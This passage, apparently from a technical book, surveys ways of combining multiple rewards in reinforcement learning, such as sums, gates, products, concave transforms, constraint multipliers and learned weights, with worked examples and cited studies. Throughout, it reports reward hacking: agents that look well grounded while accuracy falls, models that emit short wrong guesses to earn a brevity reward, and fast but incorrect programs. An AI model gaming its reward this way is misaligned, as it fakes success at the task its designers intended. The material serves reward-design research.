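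At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, this had fallen to about 19.9%. Over the same period, the training score had climbed to about 0.50, and the agent was scoring about 88% for using the retrieved text. Verma says the agent learned to search a lot and look well grounded. But the log for step 1,000 shows only about one search per question, which looks more like an agent avoiding the search penalties. At step 1,302, its outputs became too long and training collapsed. With the length limit doubled, training collapsed again at step 1,416.

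Verma replaced the sum with

reward = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·(behaviour terms), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The factor multiplying the behaviour terms is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. Good behaviour therefore adds nothing to the reward if the answer is entirely wrong.

According to Verma, this stopped the exploitation. The size of the improvement is hard to determine because the final agent also included other changes to training, and two evaluations of it, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. In a later comparison, the version without the gate did worse but did not collapse, so the sum explains the falling accuracy better than it explains the collapse. Dropping the behaviour terms altogether did not work either, because an agent trained on F1 alone searched excessively and collapsed by about step 600.

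### Gating

Verma's formula is a smooth form of gating, the device behind kindness that counts only between equals. In the example, write C for correctness (0 or 1) and B for the total behaviour reward (0 to 1.2). The simplest gate is

reward = C + C·B.

A wrong answer now earns nothing however well the model behaves. A correct answer still earns 1.0 with no good behaviours and 2.2 with all three. The product C·B is an interaction term, and no choice of weights on C and B alone can reproduce its effect.

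The best controlled evidence comes from Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of fewer than 200 tokens. In a second test, the other reward was for a negative final answer, which is correct for only about 5% of the problems. Their gate, with both rewards equal to 0 or 1, was

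correctness·(1 + λ·other reward)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, an answer that earns both rewards gets 1, a correct answer that misses the other reward gets 0.5, and every wrong answer gets 0. The table shows some results for a 4-billion-parameter model. "Solved" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

| Reward | Short answers: solved | Short answers: average tokens | Short answers: correct and short | Negative answers: solved |
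|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% | 63.4% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% | 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% | 61.6% |
| Lower of the two rewards | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% | 63.2% |

With both weights set to 1, the model stopped working through problems and wrote only a guess. Compensation between the two rewards fully explains this. The guesses were always short and were right 20.7% of the time, so they earned 1.207 on average. A model that solved every problem but used 200 or more tokens each time would have earned only 1.

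Compensation does not explain every failure. Even with a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the other reward, a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up giving almost only negative answers. It was right at most 3% of the time, for a weighted reward of about 0.13. The same model trained on correctness alone was right 31% of the time and would have received about 0.28 under those weights. So training ended at a policy with less than half the reward of another that the model could learn.

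Li and colleagues trace this to GRPO's division by the spread of rewards in each group. If no answer in a group is correct, the weight on the other reward cancels out, as it did for the household agents that learned to predict their surroundings. Lowering the weight delayed the takeover but didn't prevent it. In their main comparison, they removed the division only with equal weights, where negative answers do have the higher total, so it is still unclear whether removing it would have prevented the takeover with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

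The gate also worked for programming, where the second reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds. Training on the equally weighted sum produced fast programs that were wrong, and the share of problems solved fell to 35.0%, from 59.3% with correctness alone. With the gate, the share was 59.5%, and the programs ran about 11% faster than those of the model trained only on correctness.

### What a gate costs

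A gate makes the training signal sparser. If a model gets 2% of its answers right and training compares groups of eight outputs, about 85% of the groups contain no correct answer. Under a hard gate, every output in those groups earns zero, so the model learns nothing from them, not even the format. Verma recommends getting the model to succeed sometimes before adding a gate, either by training it on worked examples or by giving partial credit.

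Gating penalties is riskier than gating bonuses. Three of the four behaviour terms in Verma's formula are penalties, and the gate switches them off when the answer is entirely wrong. An agent that is going to fail anyway can then make twenty useless searches without penalty. Later in the book, Verma advises always applying the penalties for malformed calls, unsafe actions and repeated actions, and gating extras such as efficiency.

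A gate also makes independent rewards dependent. Suppose 30% of answers are correct and 50% are well formatted, independently. If the model earns the format reward only for correct answers, the correlation between the rewards rises from 0 to 0.64. The rewards also no longer have a product range, because a wrong answer can't earn the format reward. A later step that adjusts for correlation can then cause harm, as whitening did when it turned a gated format reward into a penalty.

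Finally, the designer has to know which reward should be the gate. When this is unclear, Li and colleagues propose training the model briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the model least, since shortcuts tend to produce text that the original model would almost never write. This test selected correctness every time, but they warn that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches what the designer wants. Their method also assumes that one reward deserves priority.

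### Multiplying the rewards

A gate protects one reward. Multiplying the rewards protects all of them, because a zero on any factor makes the whole product zero. In the example, let the behaviour factor be the share of the three behaviours that the model shows:

| Answer | Sum | Gate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no good behaviours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, all three | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
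| Correct, one | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| Correct, all three | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1 |

Multiplying the two rewards gives no credit for a correct answer without good behaviours, which is too harsh if correctness is the main goal. Multiplication suits cases where each goal is worthless without the other, such as a medicine that has to be both safe and effective.

In a product, multiplying one factor by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking of policies but adding a constant can, which is the reverse of a sum. Weighting a factor therefore has no effect on the ranking, so the designer has to use powers instead, as in C^β·B^(1−β). The designer also has to shift penalties before multiplying them. Otherwise an energy reward of −3 and a comfort reward of −2 give +6, which beats the +1 from two rewards of −1, although −3 and −2 are both worse than −1.

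The product can also be very hard to learn from. Li and colleagues trained a model on the lower of the two rewards, which equals the product when both rewards are 0 or 1. The model ended up with nine-token guesses, as it had with the sum. Its guesses earned an average of 0.205, although the model trained with the gate would have earned 0.332 under the same rule, so training missed a better policy. This is probably because a long, correct solution earns nothing under the product, while a lucky guess earns the full reward. The model gets no credit for first learning to solve problems at length and then shortening its solutions later.

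### Making losses count for more than gains

A milder approach keeps the sum but first passes each reward through a concave function, one that flattens out as the reward rises. Losses then count for more than gains of the same size. The result is often called soft maximin, because it leans towards the worst-off reward without ignoring the others. One such function is

f(x) = ln(1 + x) for gains, f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ for losses,

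where a loss is a negative x. To make up for a loss of 0.1 on one reward, the agent needs a gain of about 0.11 on the other. For a loss of 1 it needs about 4.6, and for a loss of 2 about 594. Compensation remains possible but soon becomes absurdly expensive.

The function doesn't help with the example as it stands. The three behaviours become 3·ln(1.4), or 1.01, and the correct answer becomes ln(2), or 0.69, so the wrong answer still scores higher. For the function to help, a wrong answer has to get a negative reward. If a correct answer counts as 0 and a wrong one as −1, the wrong answer with all three behaviours scores −0.71 and the correct answer with none scores 0.

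Because correctness and each behaviour have only two levels, the function has the same effect here as a plain weighted sum. It only sets new gaps between those levels, 1.72 for correctness and 0.34 for each behaviour, so six such behaviours would again outweigh a correct answer. The curve matters only for rewards that vary by degrees, and even then the transformed rewards are added, with no interaction term.

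Early experiments with this function in 2022 used small grid worlds. In one, the agent needed both food and drink. On the food square, it gained 0.1 units of food and lost 0.09 of drink per step. On the drink square, it gained 0.02 of drink and lost 0.018 of food. An agent that maximised the plain sum settled on one resource. Staying on the food square, for instance, adds 0.01 to the sum at every step while the shortage of drink grows without limit. Agents with concave functions moved between the two squares.

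The treatment of gains also mattered. When the researchers added a square with valuable gold, the agent with the function above spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps there. An agent that used the exponential formula for gains as well as losses spent only 40, because that formula levels off and more gold added almost no value. In a task where the agent had to carry breakable bottles, the new function led to fewer mistakes during training than a lexicographic method with a threshold, but it did worse in a task where the agent had to push a box out of the way.

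### A sum that means "good on every count"

For language models, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a concave function from a probability. They worked with learned rewards, r, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a reference response, and under the standard model of such choices the chance of this is σ(r − reference reward). Their transformed reward is the logarithm of that chance:

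u = log σ(r − reference reward).

Adding the logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on every property.

This is another sense of independence: for a given prompt and response, whether people judge the response helpful has no bearing on whether they judge it harmless. Helpfulness and harmlessness may still be correlated across responses. Independence in this sense justifies multiplying the probabilities, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, but it doesn't justify adding the original rewards.

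In their example, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, while another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. The original rewards have the same sum for both responses, because the second response's high score on the second property makes up for its low score on the first. But the first response has an 81% chance of being good on both properties, and the second has about a 45% chance.

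Wang and colleagues trained a small model to be helpful and harmless, and compared their transformed rewards with the best of nine weighted sums. The transformed rewards did better, whether the model was allowed to drift a little or a lot from its starting point. The comparison favours them somewhat, because it measured the share of responses that scored above the original model's median on both properties, which is close to what the method aims at. The improvement also had two sources: the transformation limits how far a high score on one property can make up for a low score on the other, and it flattens out for very high scores, so the model gains less by exploiting errors in a learned reward. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage at low drift mainly to the first effect, since there is little exploitation at that stage.

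The reference response matters as much as the formula. In tests on helpfulness alone, using a fixed reference value of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than no transformation. The reference also replaces the weights, because lowering the reference for a property makes that property easier to satisfy.

The method would need careful setting in the search example. Suppose an answer has a 95% chance of passing on each property it has and a 5% chance on each it lacks. A wrong answer with all three behaviours then has about a 4% chance of passing on all four properties, while a correct answer with none of the behaviours has about a 0.01% chance. The method treats correctness like any other requirement, so it ranks the wrong answer, which lacks one property, above the correct answer, which lacks three.

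Since then, much of the work on language models has moved to rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer or a passed test. These rewards are often either 0 or 1, so applying a curve would only replace those two values with two others, and designers such as Verma, and Li and colleagues, have turned to gates.

### When a sum is good enough

Designers often want one reward to make up for a shortfall in the other. Letting one room of a house cool by half a degree is worthwhile if it saves a great deal of energy, but a gate that counted the saving only when every room was comfortable would prevent that trade. A sum is also easy to interpret, because each term's contribution is visible in the total and a unit of one reward is always worth the same amount of the other. With a gate or a product, that amount depends on how well the agent is already doing.

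There is also evidence that the choice can make little difference. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained separate reward models for twelve principles, including factuality, toxicity and conciseness, using judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The study compared seven ways of combining them:

- a weighted sum
- the lowest score
- a softened version of the lowest score
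- the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the scores
- a low quantile, which reflects the weakest third of the scores
- the median
- the geometric mean, which is a root of the product

Six of the seven functions predicted people's preferences about equally well, and better than a single reward model trained on general principles. This comparison left out the seventh, the average with a penalty for disagreement. Williams also used all seven to train GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the results. The differences were indistinguishable from noise.

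One difference between this case and the model that stopped solving problems and guessed is that many of Williams's principles overlapped. Scores on several of them rose and fell together, so there was little room to trade one for another. Correctness and brevity conflict, since a nine-token guess gets full marks for brevity but is usually wrong. None of the twelve principles seems to have offered such an easy shortcut.

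The studies also measured success differently. GPT-4-Turbo judged which of two responses was better overall, so a response's strengths could make up for its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues required success on both properties, and Li and colleagues looked at correctness by itself, so both would notice a trade-off that an overall judgment might not penalize. The amount of training may matter too. Verma's agent was doing well at step 500 but had declined by step 1,000, so the problem might not have appeared in a short run.

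The results also conflict less than they first appear to. In the short-answer test on the larger model, Li and colleagues tried seven methods without a gate, including two weighted sums, the lower of the two rewards, a constraint with an adjustable penalty and separate normalisation. All seven ended with nine-token answers and solved between 20% and 22% of the problems. The choice of function among them made almost no difference, as Williams also found. A long-winded model can most easily shorten its answers by giving wrong ones. Only the gate gave those short wrong answers no credit for brevity while still rewarding long correct answers.

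## Ways of choosing the weights

Many designers try a few weights and keep whichever gives the best results, but the β sweep in the equality-and-kindness study shows that this can easily miss the point where behaviour changes. Other methods start from something the designer may know better than a weight, such as a behaviour the agent must show, a minimum level for one reward, or how much of one reward people would give up for the other.

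### Solving for the smallest weight that works

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar calculate the weight that guarantees ethical behaviour. Their agent has a reward for its own task, a penalty for breaking norms and a bonus for praiseworthy acts. A policy is ethical if it has the highest attainable value on both the penalty and the bonus, and the designer wants the ethical policy that does best at the task. The task has a weight of 1, and the penalty and bonus share a weight w, so the share of the weight on ethics is β = w/(1 + w).

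Their theorem says that if an ethical policy exists, some finite w makes every optimal policy one that the designer wants. To see why, let E be the best ethical policy and U any unethical one. U may do better at the task, but E has the higher total once

w > (task value of U − task value of E)/(ethical value of E − ethical value of U).

An agent with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these thresholds is the largest. Any w above it rules out every unethical policy. A weighted sum still cannot rank all policies by strict priority (as shown in the section on single rewards), but here it only has to rank the right policy first.

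Checking every policy would take far too long. The algorithm therefore computes only the policies that are best for some w, which form part of the convex coverage set, and finds the weight at which the ethical one beats the rest. In the paper's example, rubbish blocks an agent's path, and the agent can throw it at a neighbour, get past without hitting anyone, or push it into a bin:

| Policy | Task | Penalty | Bonus | Best when w is |
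|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it at the neighbour | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Hit nobody, ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The last breakpoint is at w = 0.7, the solution of 2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4w. A weight of 0.71, or β of about 0.42, is therefore enough, and an agent trained in the environment with this weight learned to use the bin.

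The method counts a policy as ethical only if it earns the highest possible bonus. This makes praiseworthy acts compulsory, although an earlier paper, *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), describes them as good to do but not bad to leave undone. A designer who only wanted the agent to obey the norm could set w just above 0.24. The theorem also doesn't apply if no policy maximises both ethical rewards, for example when the agent can earn a bonus only by breaking a norm.

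Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the same kind of sum to stop a Pac-Man agent from eating ghosts. A theorem prover identified the forbidden moves. Neufeld reports that the approach worked whatever the size of the punishment. This is less surprising if the designer solves for the weight w after setting the punishment, because halving the punishment doubles the required w.

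### One environment, two required weights

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, applied the method to a simulated delivery agent. The agent had to carry a package across a bridge without pushing anyone off, and rescue people who fell into the water. To behave ethically, the agent needed a weight of w = 0.53 (β ≈ 0.35) when it began at the usual starting position, and w = 3.56 (β ≈ 0.78) to do so from every possible state.

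The state that needs the higher weight is one in which the agent has almost reached the delivery point and must turn back to rescue someone. Discounting makes this expensive, as a calculation with invented distances shows. Suppose that γ = 0.9, a delivery earns 1 and a rescue earns w. From the start, the agent could deliver at step 10, or rescue someone at step 5 and deliver at step 14. It should choose the rescue if

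w·0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁴ > 0.9¹⁰, which means w > 0.20.

Next to the delivery point, it could deliver at once, or rescue someone at step 10 and deliver at step 20. It should now choose the rescue only if

w·0.9¹⁰ + 0.9²⁰ > 1, which means w > 2.52.

The simulation's design probably widens the gap. Each run ended on delivery, so the agent could not deliver first and rescue afterwards. In another layout, a trained agent walked around the delivery point to avoid ending the run too soon.

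The lower weight, 0.53, is enough for an agent that always starts in the same place and follows the best policy exactly. An agent that makes mistakes can end up in states where 0.53 is too low, so the higher weight is safer.

Dargasz trained an agent with w = 3.45, slightly below the calculated minimum. In 1,000 test runs it always delivered the package, never pushed anyone, and made a rescue in all 874 runs in which someone fell in. If someone was on the bridge, it waited for them to move before making the rescue. A second agent, which followed a strict rule that rescue comes first, pushed someone in each of the 44 conflicts it met. The weighted agent avoided this because it could compare a short delay with the harm of a push. It also learned where one person was going to fall and waited there, since it was rewarded for rescues but not for preventing falls.

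The minimum ethical weight changed with the layout. It rose from 1.95 to 2.2 when Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge, and from 1.95 to 2.49 when a person blocked the right bridge instead of the left. Dargasz concludes that the designer must recalculate the weight after each change. That is necessary for finding the minimum, but any weight above 3.56 would have been high enough in every layout for which Dargasz reports a minimum. The method calculates the minimum because a larger ethical weight makes the task reward a smaller part of what the agent learns from.

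Computation is a bigger obstacle. On a 9 × 9 map with three bridges and four people, the algorithm had not finished after two hours. Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) developed a version based on deep learning because the exact method for several agents works only on small problems. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* extends the approach to several values ranked by priority. In its autonomous vehicle example, the vehicle's behaviour depends on how the designer ranks safety, comfort and the vehicle's own goal.

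A designer may not want such strict priorities. In one of Dargasz's layouts, a person in the water needed help but was in no danger of drowning. The agent could have taken a slightly longer route and delivered its package on the way, but the calculated weight made it go straight to the person.

### Setting a floor and finding its price

A designer may find it easier to name a minimum level, c, for the second reward and ask for as much of the first as possible. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this requirement into a weight. It gives the agent the total

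V1 + λ·(V2 − c),

where λ is the multiplier. Since c is the same for every policy, this ranks policies like a weighted sum with β = 1/(1 + λ).

The multiplier is the price of the floor. Let F(c) be the highest V1 attainable when V2 must be at least c, with randomised policies allowed. If the floor is binding and λ is right, the policy that attains F(c) also has the highest weighted sum, so every policy satisfies

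V1 + λ·V2 ≤ F(c) + λ·c.

If the floor rises by a small amount ε, any policy that meets it has V2 of at least c + ε, so its V1 is at most F(c) − λ·ε. Raising the floor therefore reduces the highest achievable V1 by at least λ per unit. By the same argument, lowering the floor increases it by at most λ per unit. Along a straight stretch of the Pareto front, both rates equal λ.

The four invented policies from the section on β illustrate this: P (10, 0), Q (7, 6), R (4, 7) and S (0, 10). With a floor of 7 on V2, the best mixture uses Q three quarters of the time and S otherwise, which gives V1 = 5.25. With a floor of 8, it uses each half the time, and V1 falls to 3.5. Raising the floor by 1 therefore lowers V1 by 1.75, so β = 1/(1 + 1.75) = 4/11, which is the breakpoint between Q and S. Every floor between 6 and 10 leads to this same weight but a different mixture, so the floor is more informative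 than the weight.

Training usually finds λ by trial and error, raising it when V2 is below the floor and lowering it when V2 is above. Suppose the floor is 7 and each step changes λ by a tenth of the gap. At λ = 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7, the best policy is Q, which falls 1 short, so λ rises by 0.1 each time. At 1.8, the best policy is S, which exceeds the floor by 3, so λ drops back to 1.5. The agent uses Q for three updates out of every four, the same proportion as in the best mixture. But if the designer stops training and keeps only the latest policy, it will be either Q, which misses the floor, or S, which earns none of the first reward. If the floor were unattainable, such as 11, λ would rise forever.

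Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied this method to a language model in *Safe RLHF* (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback). They had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. They then trained the language model to raise its average helpfulness score, while a multiplier kept the average harm score within a limit. They did not have to decide in advance how much helpfulness to give up for a given reduction in harm. However, a limit on the average allows many very safe answers to make up for a few very harmful ones.

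A multiplier does not prevent every kind of exploitation, either. In the short-answer test by Li and colleagues, a constraint with an adjustable penalty produced the same nine-token guesses as the fixed sums. Limits can also conflict. Dargasz notes that if no pushing and no drowning are allowed, an agent that can prevent one only by causing the other could have no permitted action.

### Asking people about trade-offs

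Weights can also come from the people the agent serves. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine an assistant that books a flight for its owner, Alice. There are four flights, and the best one depends on how much Alice would pay to save an hour:

| Flight | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
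| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | more than $3 |

The assistant could ask Alice how much she would pay to save an hour. If she would pay up to $2, the weights are 1 per dollar and 2 per hour, or β = 1/3 on money. It could also infer the weights from her choices. If she buys the $2 flight, an hour is worth between $0.25 and $1.33 to her. This range is narrow enough to choose among the same four flights again, but too wide to tell whether she would pay an extra $1 to save an hour on another route.

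People also answer inconsistently, so it is safer to keep a probability for each possible weight than to rule any out. Suppose an hour is equally likely to be worth $0.10, $0.50, $2 or $5 to Alice, and she makes the choice that fits her true value 90% of the time. If she pays $1 to save an hour, the probability of each of the two lower values drops from 25% to 5%, and that of each of the two higher values rises to 45%, so the next question should distinguish between $2 and $5.

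*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) learns rewards from several people's demonstrations of social norms and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It tunes a single agent interactively, which avoids training many policies. Peschl and colleagues tested it on simulated delivery and emergency tasks in which norms conflict.

When people are asked how important each goal is, their answers have no definite meaning unless the question states a range for each goal. Suppose Alice says that time is twice as important as money. On the four flights, the fares span $8 and the durations span 8 hours. If she means that going from the slowest flight to the fastest is worth twice as much as going from the most expensive to the cheapest, an hour is worth $2. If the fares instead ran from $100 to $900, the same statement would make an hour worth $200. A designer who enters weights of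 2 per hour and 1 per dollar would value an hour at $2 in both cases.

It is better to ask Alice to imagine a flight that is both the slowest and the most expensive, and to compare the value of improving each attribute to its best level. The coefficients k1 and k2 in Keeney's utility formula measure the values of these two improvements. The ranges matter for equality and kindness too. The equality reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma study has a range of only 0.6, so a designer who values a full improvement in equality as much as a full improvement in kindness should set β to 0.625, not 0.5.

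In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) suggest building personal utility functions from PRISM, a large survey dataset in which people rated language-model answers and reported how important attributes such as factuality and safety were to them. Turning those reports into weights requires knowing what range of factuality or safety each person had in mind.

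### Learning a policy for every weight

A designer can postpone choosing the weights by training one network for all of them. The network takes the weights as an extra input and is trained on many randomly chosen values. After training, the user can adjust the weights and see how the behaviour changes.

With a weighted sum, the behaviour stays the same between breakpoints and jumps when β crosses one. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, therefore use a smooth form of Chebyshev scalarisation. They prove that, if the agent can randomise and there are finitely many states and actions, each preference with positive weights leads to exactly one pair of values on the Pareto front, and every pair on the front corresponds to some preference. Small changes in preference also cause small changes in the result, as long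 as no weight is too close to zero.

The algorithm still uses weighted sums internally. At each update it calculates new weights, giving more to rewards that are far from their best attainable values, and improves the policy for those weights without moving far from the previous one. Each reward's new weight is proportional to

ω·exp(ω·shortfall/τ),

where ω is the user's preference for that reward and τ controls the smoothing. With the four invented policies, an ideal point of (10, 10), preferences of 1/3 and 2/3, and τ = 1, the weight on the first reward is about 9% if the current policy is Q and 93% if it is S. The updates therefore push the agent away from both ends, towards a mixture.

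Kubo and colleagues ranked six methods on each of eight tasks with discrete actions. Their full method had an average rank of 1.75 on hypervolume, against 3.75 for the best rival and 4.25 for a weighted sum. The ranks were much closer on the average utility for users with different linear weights, at 3.12, 3.38 and 3.88, with margins of error of about half a rank. The rival method C-MORL spaced its policies more evenly. On tasks with continuous actions, a simplified version of their method tied with the best rival on hypervolume. Ranks do not show how large the differences were, and the proofs do not cover neural networks.

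The user has to judge a preference ω in this method by its outcomes, because a value such as 1/3 doesn't specify how much of one reward the agent will give up for another. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent by Harland and colleagues that does part of this for the user. It watches how the user reacts after each action, and if the user is displeased, it apologises, updates its estimate of the user's preferences and switches to another policy. For large language models, where learning a policy for every trade-off may be impractical, Vamplew and colleagues point to a method that trains one copy of the model per goal and blends the copies' parameters.

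### Changing the weights during training

Some methods change the weights because a model masters some goals sooner than others. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue that once a model has mastered a goal, the remaining differences in that reward are mostly noise. In a tool-calling task, the reward for correct calls levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was still rising. Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (*SAW*), sets each weight in proportion to the reward's coefficient of variation, which is its spread divided by its average over the current batch of outputs. A reward with an average of 0.95 and a spread of 0.02 would get 2% of the weight if the other reward's average and spread were both 0.3.

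He and colleagues added the method to both GRPO and GDPO:

| Test | Algorithm | Equal weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B model | GRPO | 32.55% | 33.53% |
| Tool calling, 1.5B model | GDPO | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| Tool calling, 3B model | GRPO | 36.27% | 36.35% |
| Tool calling, 3B model | GDPO | 35.58% | 36.62% |
| Summaries, score out of 20 | GRPO | 18.20 | 18.80 |
| Summaries, score out of 20 | GDPO | 18.80 | 19.07 |

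All six differences favour SAW, but most are small, and the smallest is 0.08 percentage points. SAW has a clearer advantage in speed. An older method that adjusts weights by comparing the rewards' gradients did about as well in most tests, but it made each training step 159% to 189% slower, while SAW made it less than 3% slower. He and colleagues tested only two rewards at a time.

SAW's formula gives little weight to a reward that almost every output earns, which matters for safety. If a share q of the outputs earn an all-or-nothing reward, its coefficient of variation is √((1−q)/q), which is about 10 when q is 1%, 1 when q is 50%, and 0.1 when q is 99%. Suppose 99% of answers are safe and half are correct. When added to GRPO, SAW would give safety a tenth of the weight of correctness, so a rare unsafe answer would count for little. The effect is milder with GDPO, which divides each reward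 by its spread. SAW multiplies by the spread again, so each reward ends up roughly divided by its average, and safety would count about half as much as correctness.

To control how much each goal matters, He and colleagues recommend multiplying SAW's weights by fixed priorities. But those priorities are also weights, and SAW includes no method for choosing them.

### What happens when the weights are wrong

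Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early set of experiments on badly chosen rewards. They trained agents on a flawed reward and measured the true one. In four of their nine cases, the flawed reward had the right components but gave one of them too little weight:

| Task | Component with too little weight | Did the true reward fall as models grew? |
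|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic control | Penalty for lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 policy | Cost to health | No |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Smooth movement | No |

In the other five cases, the reward measured the wrong thing or covered too small an area, and the true reward fell in four of them. A wrong weight therefore did less damage than a wrong measure in these experiments, though nine cases are too few to establish a rule. In Riverraid, the true reward also fell, after an initial rise, when Pan and colleagues varied the length of training instead of the size of the model.

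Breakpoints may be one reason a wrong weight can be harmless at first. Suppose β should be 0.6 but the designer sets it to 0.7, and a small model can learn only Q and S from the four invented policies. Q is best at both weights, so the error has no effect. A larger model that can also learn P will choose it at β = 0.7, where P scores 7 and Q scores 6.7. At the correct weight, P scores only 6 and Q scores 6.6, so the larger model does worse. A designer who tests the weights on a small model could miss the error.

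More recent experiments with language models showed that the training algorithm can also override the weights, as normalisation did in Wang's household tasks.

### Acting while the weights are uncertain

The sources of evidence about someone's weights may disagree. In the flight example, Alice has asked for the shortest flight, which suggests penalties of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. If the assistant considers the two equally likely, the expected penalties are:

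| Flight | If her words are right | If her bookings are right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 | 50 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | 35 |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 40 |
| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 | 50 |

An assistant that has to book immediately should choose the $2 flight, just as it would if it were certain of the average weights, 5 per dollar and 5 per hour. In any weighted sum, the expected total depends only on the average of each weight. Uncertainty about the weights matters only when the assistant can learn more. If Alice can tell it which weights are right, the penalty falls from 35 to 18, so the question is worth asking unless the penalty for asking her is more than 17.

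The average also depends on how each hypothesis is scaled. Penalties of 90 and 10 express the same trade-off as 9 and 1, but using them for the second hypothesis would make the $1 flight best. Alice's behaviour doesn't determine the right scale. One convention is to divide each pair of weights by its sum, but the effect of this depends on the units, as β does.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn against combining conflicting sources by multiplying their probabilities. If each source strongly favours different weights and one is wrong, every possible weight looks very unlikely, and the result may be meaningless. They prefer a broader distribution that includes the trade-offs in between, such as those that favour the $2 and $6 flights. When the same behaviour is best according to both sources, the agent can go ahead without asking. It should also avoid actions that would stop it from serving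 the other possible preferences later. They tested their methods only in a toy environment, and found that considering more possibilities gave the agent less guidance on what to do.

### When people disagree

More evidence cannot settle the weights if people want different things. Suppose five people will share one policy. Four of them put a weight of 0.9 on the first reward, and the fifth puts 0.1 on it. Of the four invented policies, P is worth 9 to each member of the majority and 1 to the fifth person, while Q is worth 6.9 to each member of the majority and 6.1 to the fifth person.

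Vamplew and colleagues point out that a utility function meant to represent everyone may simply reflect average preferences and neglect minorities. They describe two alternatives. The generalised Gini function sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the most weight. Nash welfare multiplies the utilities and takes a root, which for five people is the fifth root. The table uses Gini weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, divided by 15:

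| Rule | P | Q | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.40 | 6.74 | P |
| Generalised Gini | 6.33 | 6.63 | Q |
| Nash welfare | 5.80 | 6.73 | Q |

Averaging the five weights gives β = 0.74, which also selects P. A majority vote would give the same result. Harsanyi's theorem supports using some weighted sum of people's utilities, and the two alternatives avoid this conclusion by rejecting one of its premises.

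Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the fifth person reported utilities ten times as large, the average would select S, their favourite policy. Nash welfare would still select Q, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every policy's product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. Like other products, Nash welfare depends on what counts as zero for each person and doesn't work with negative utilities.

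People could instead vote on a set of trained policies, so they wouldn't have to think about weights. Vamplew and colleagues expect this to be slow and subject to the known problems of voting systems. Representing many people or values is also technically difficult, because most current multi-objective algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives, and most studies use two to four. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's well-known theory of human values lists ten values, and giving every affected person a separate objective could require far more objectives than that.
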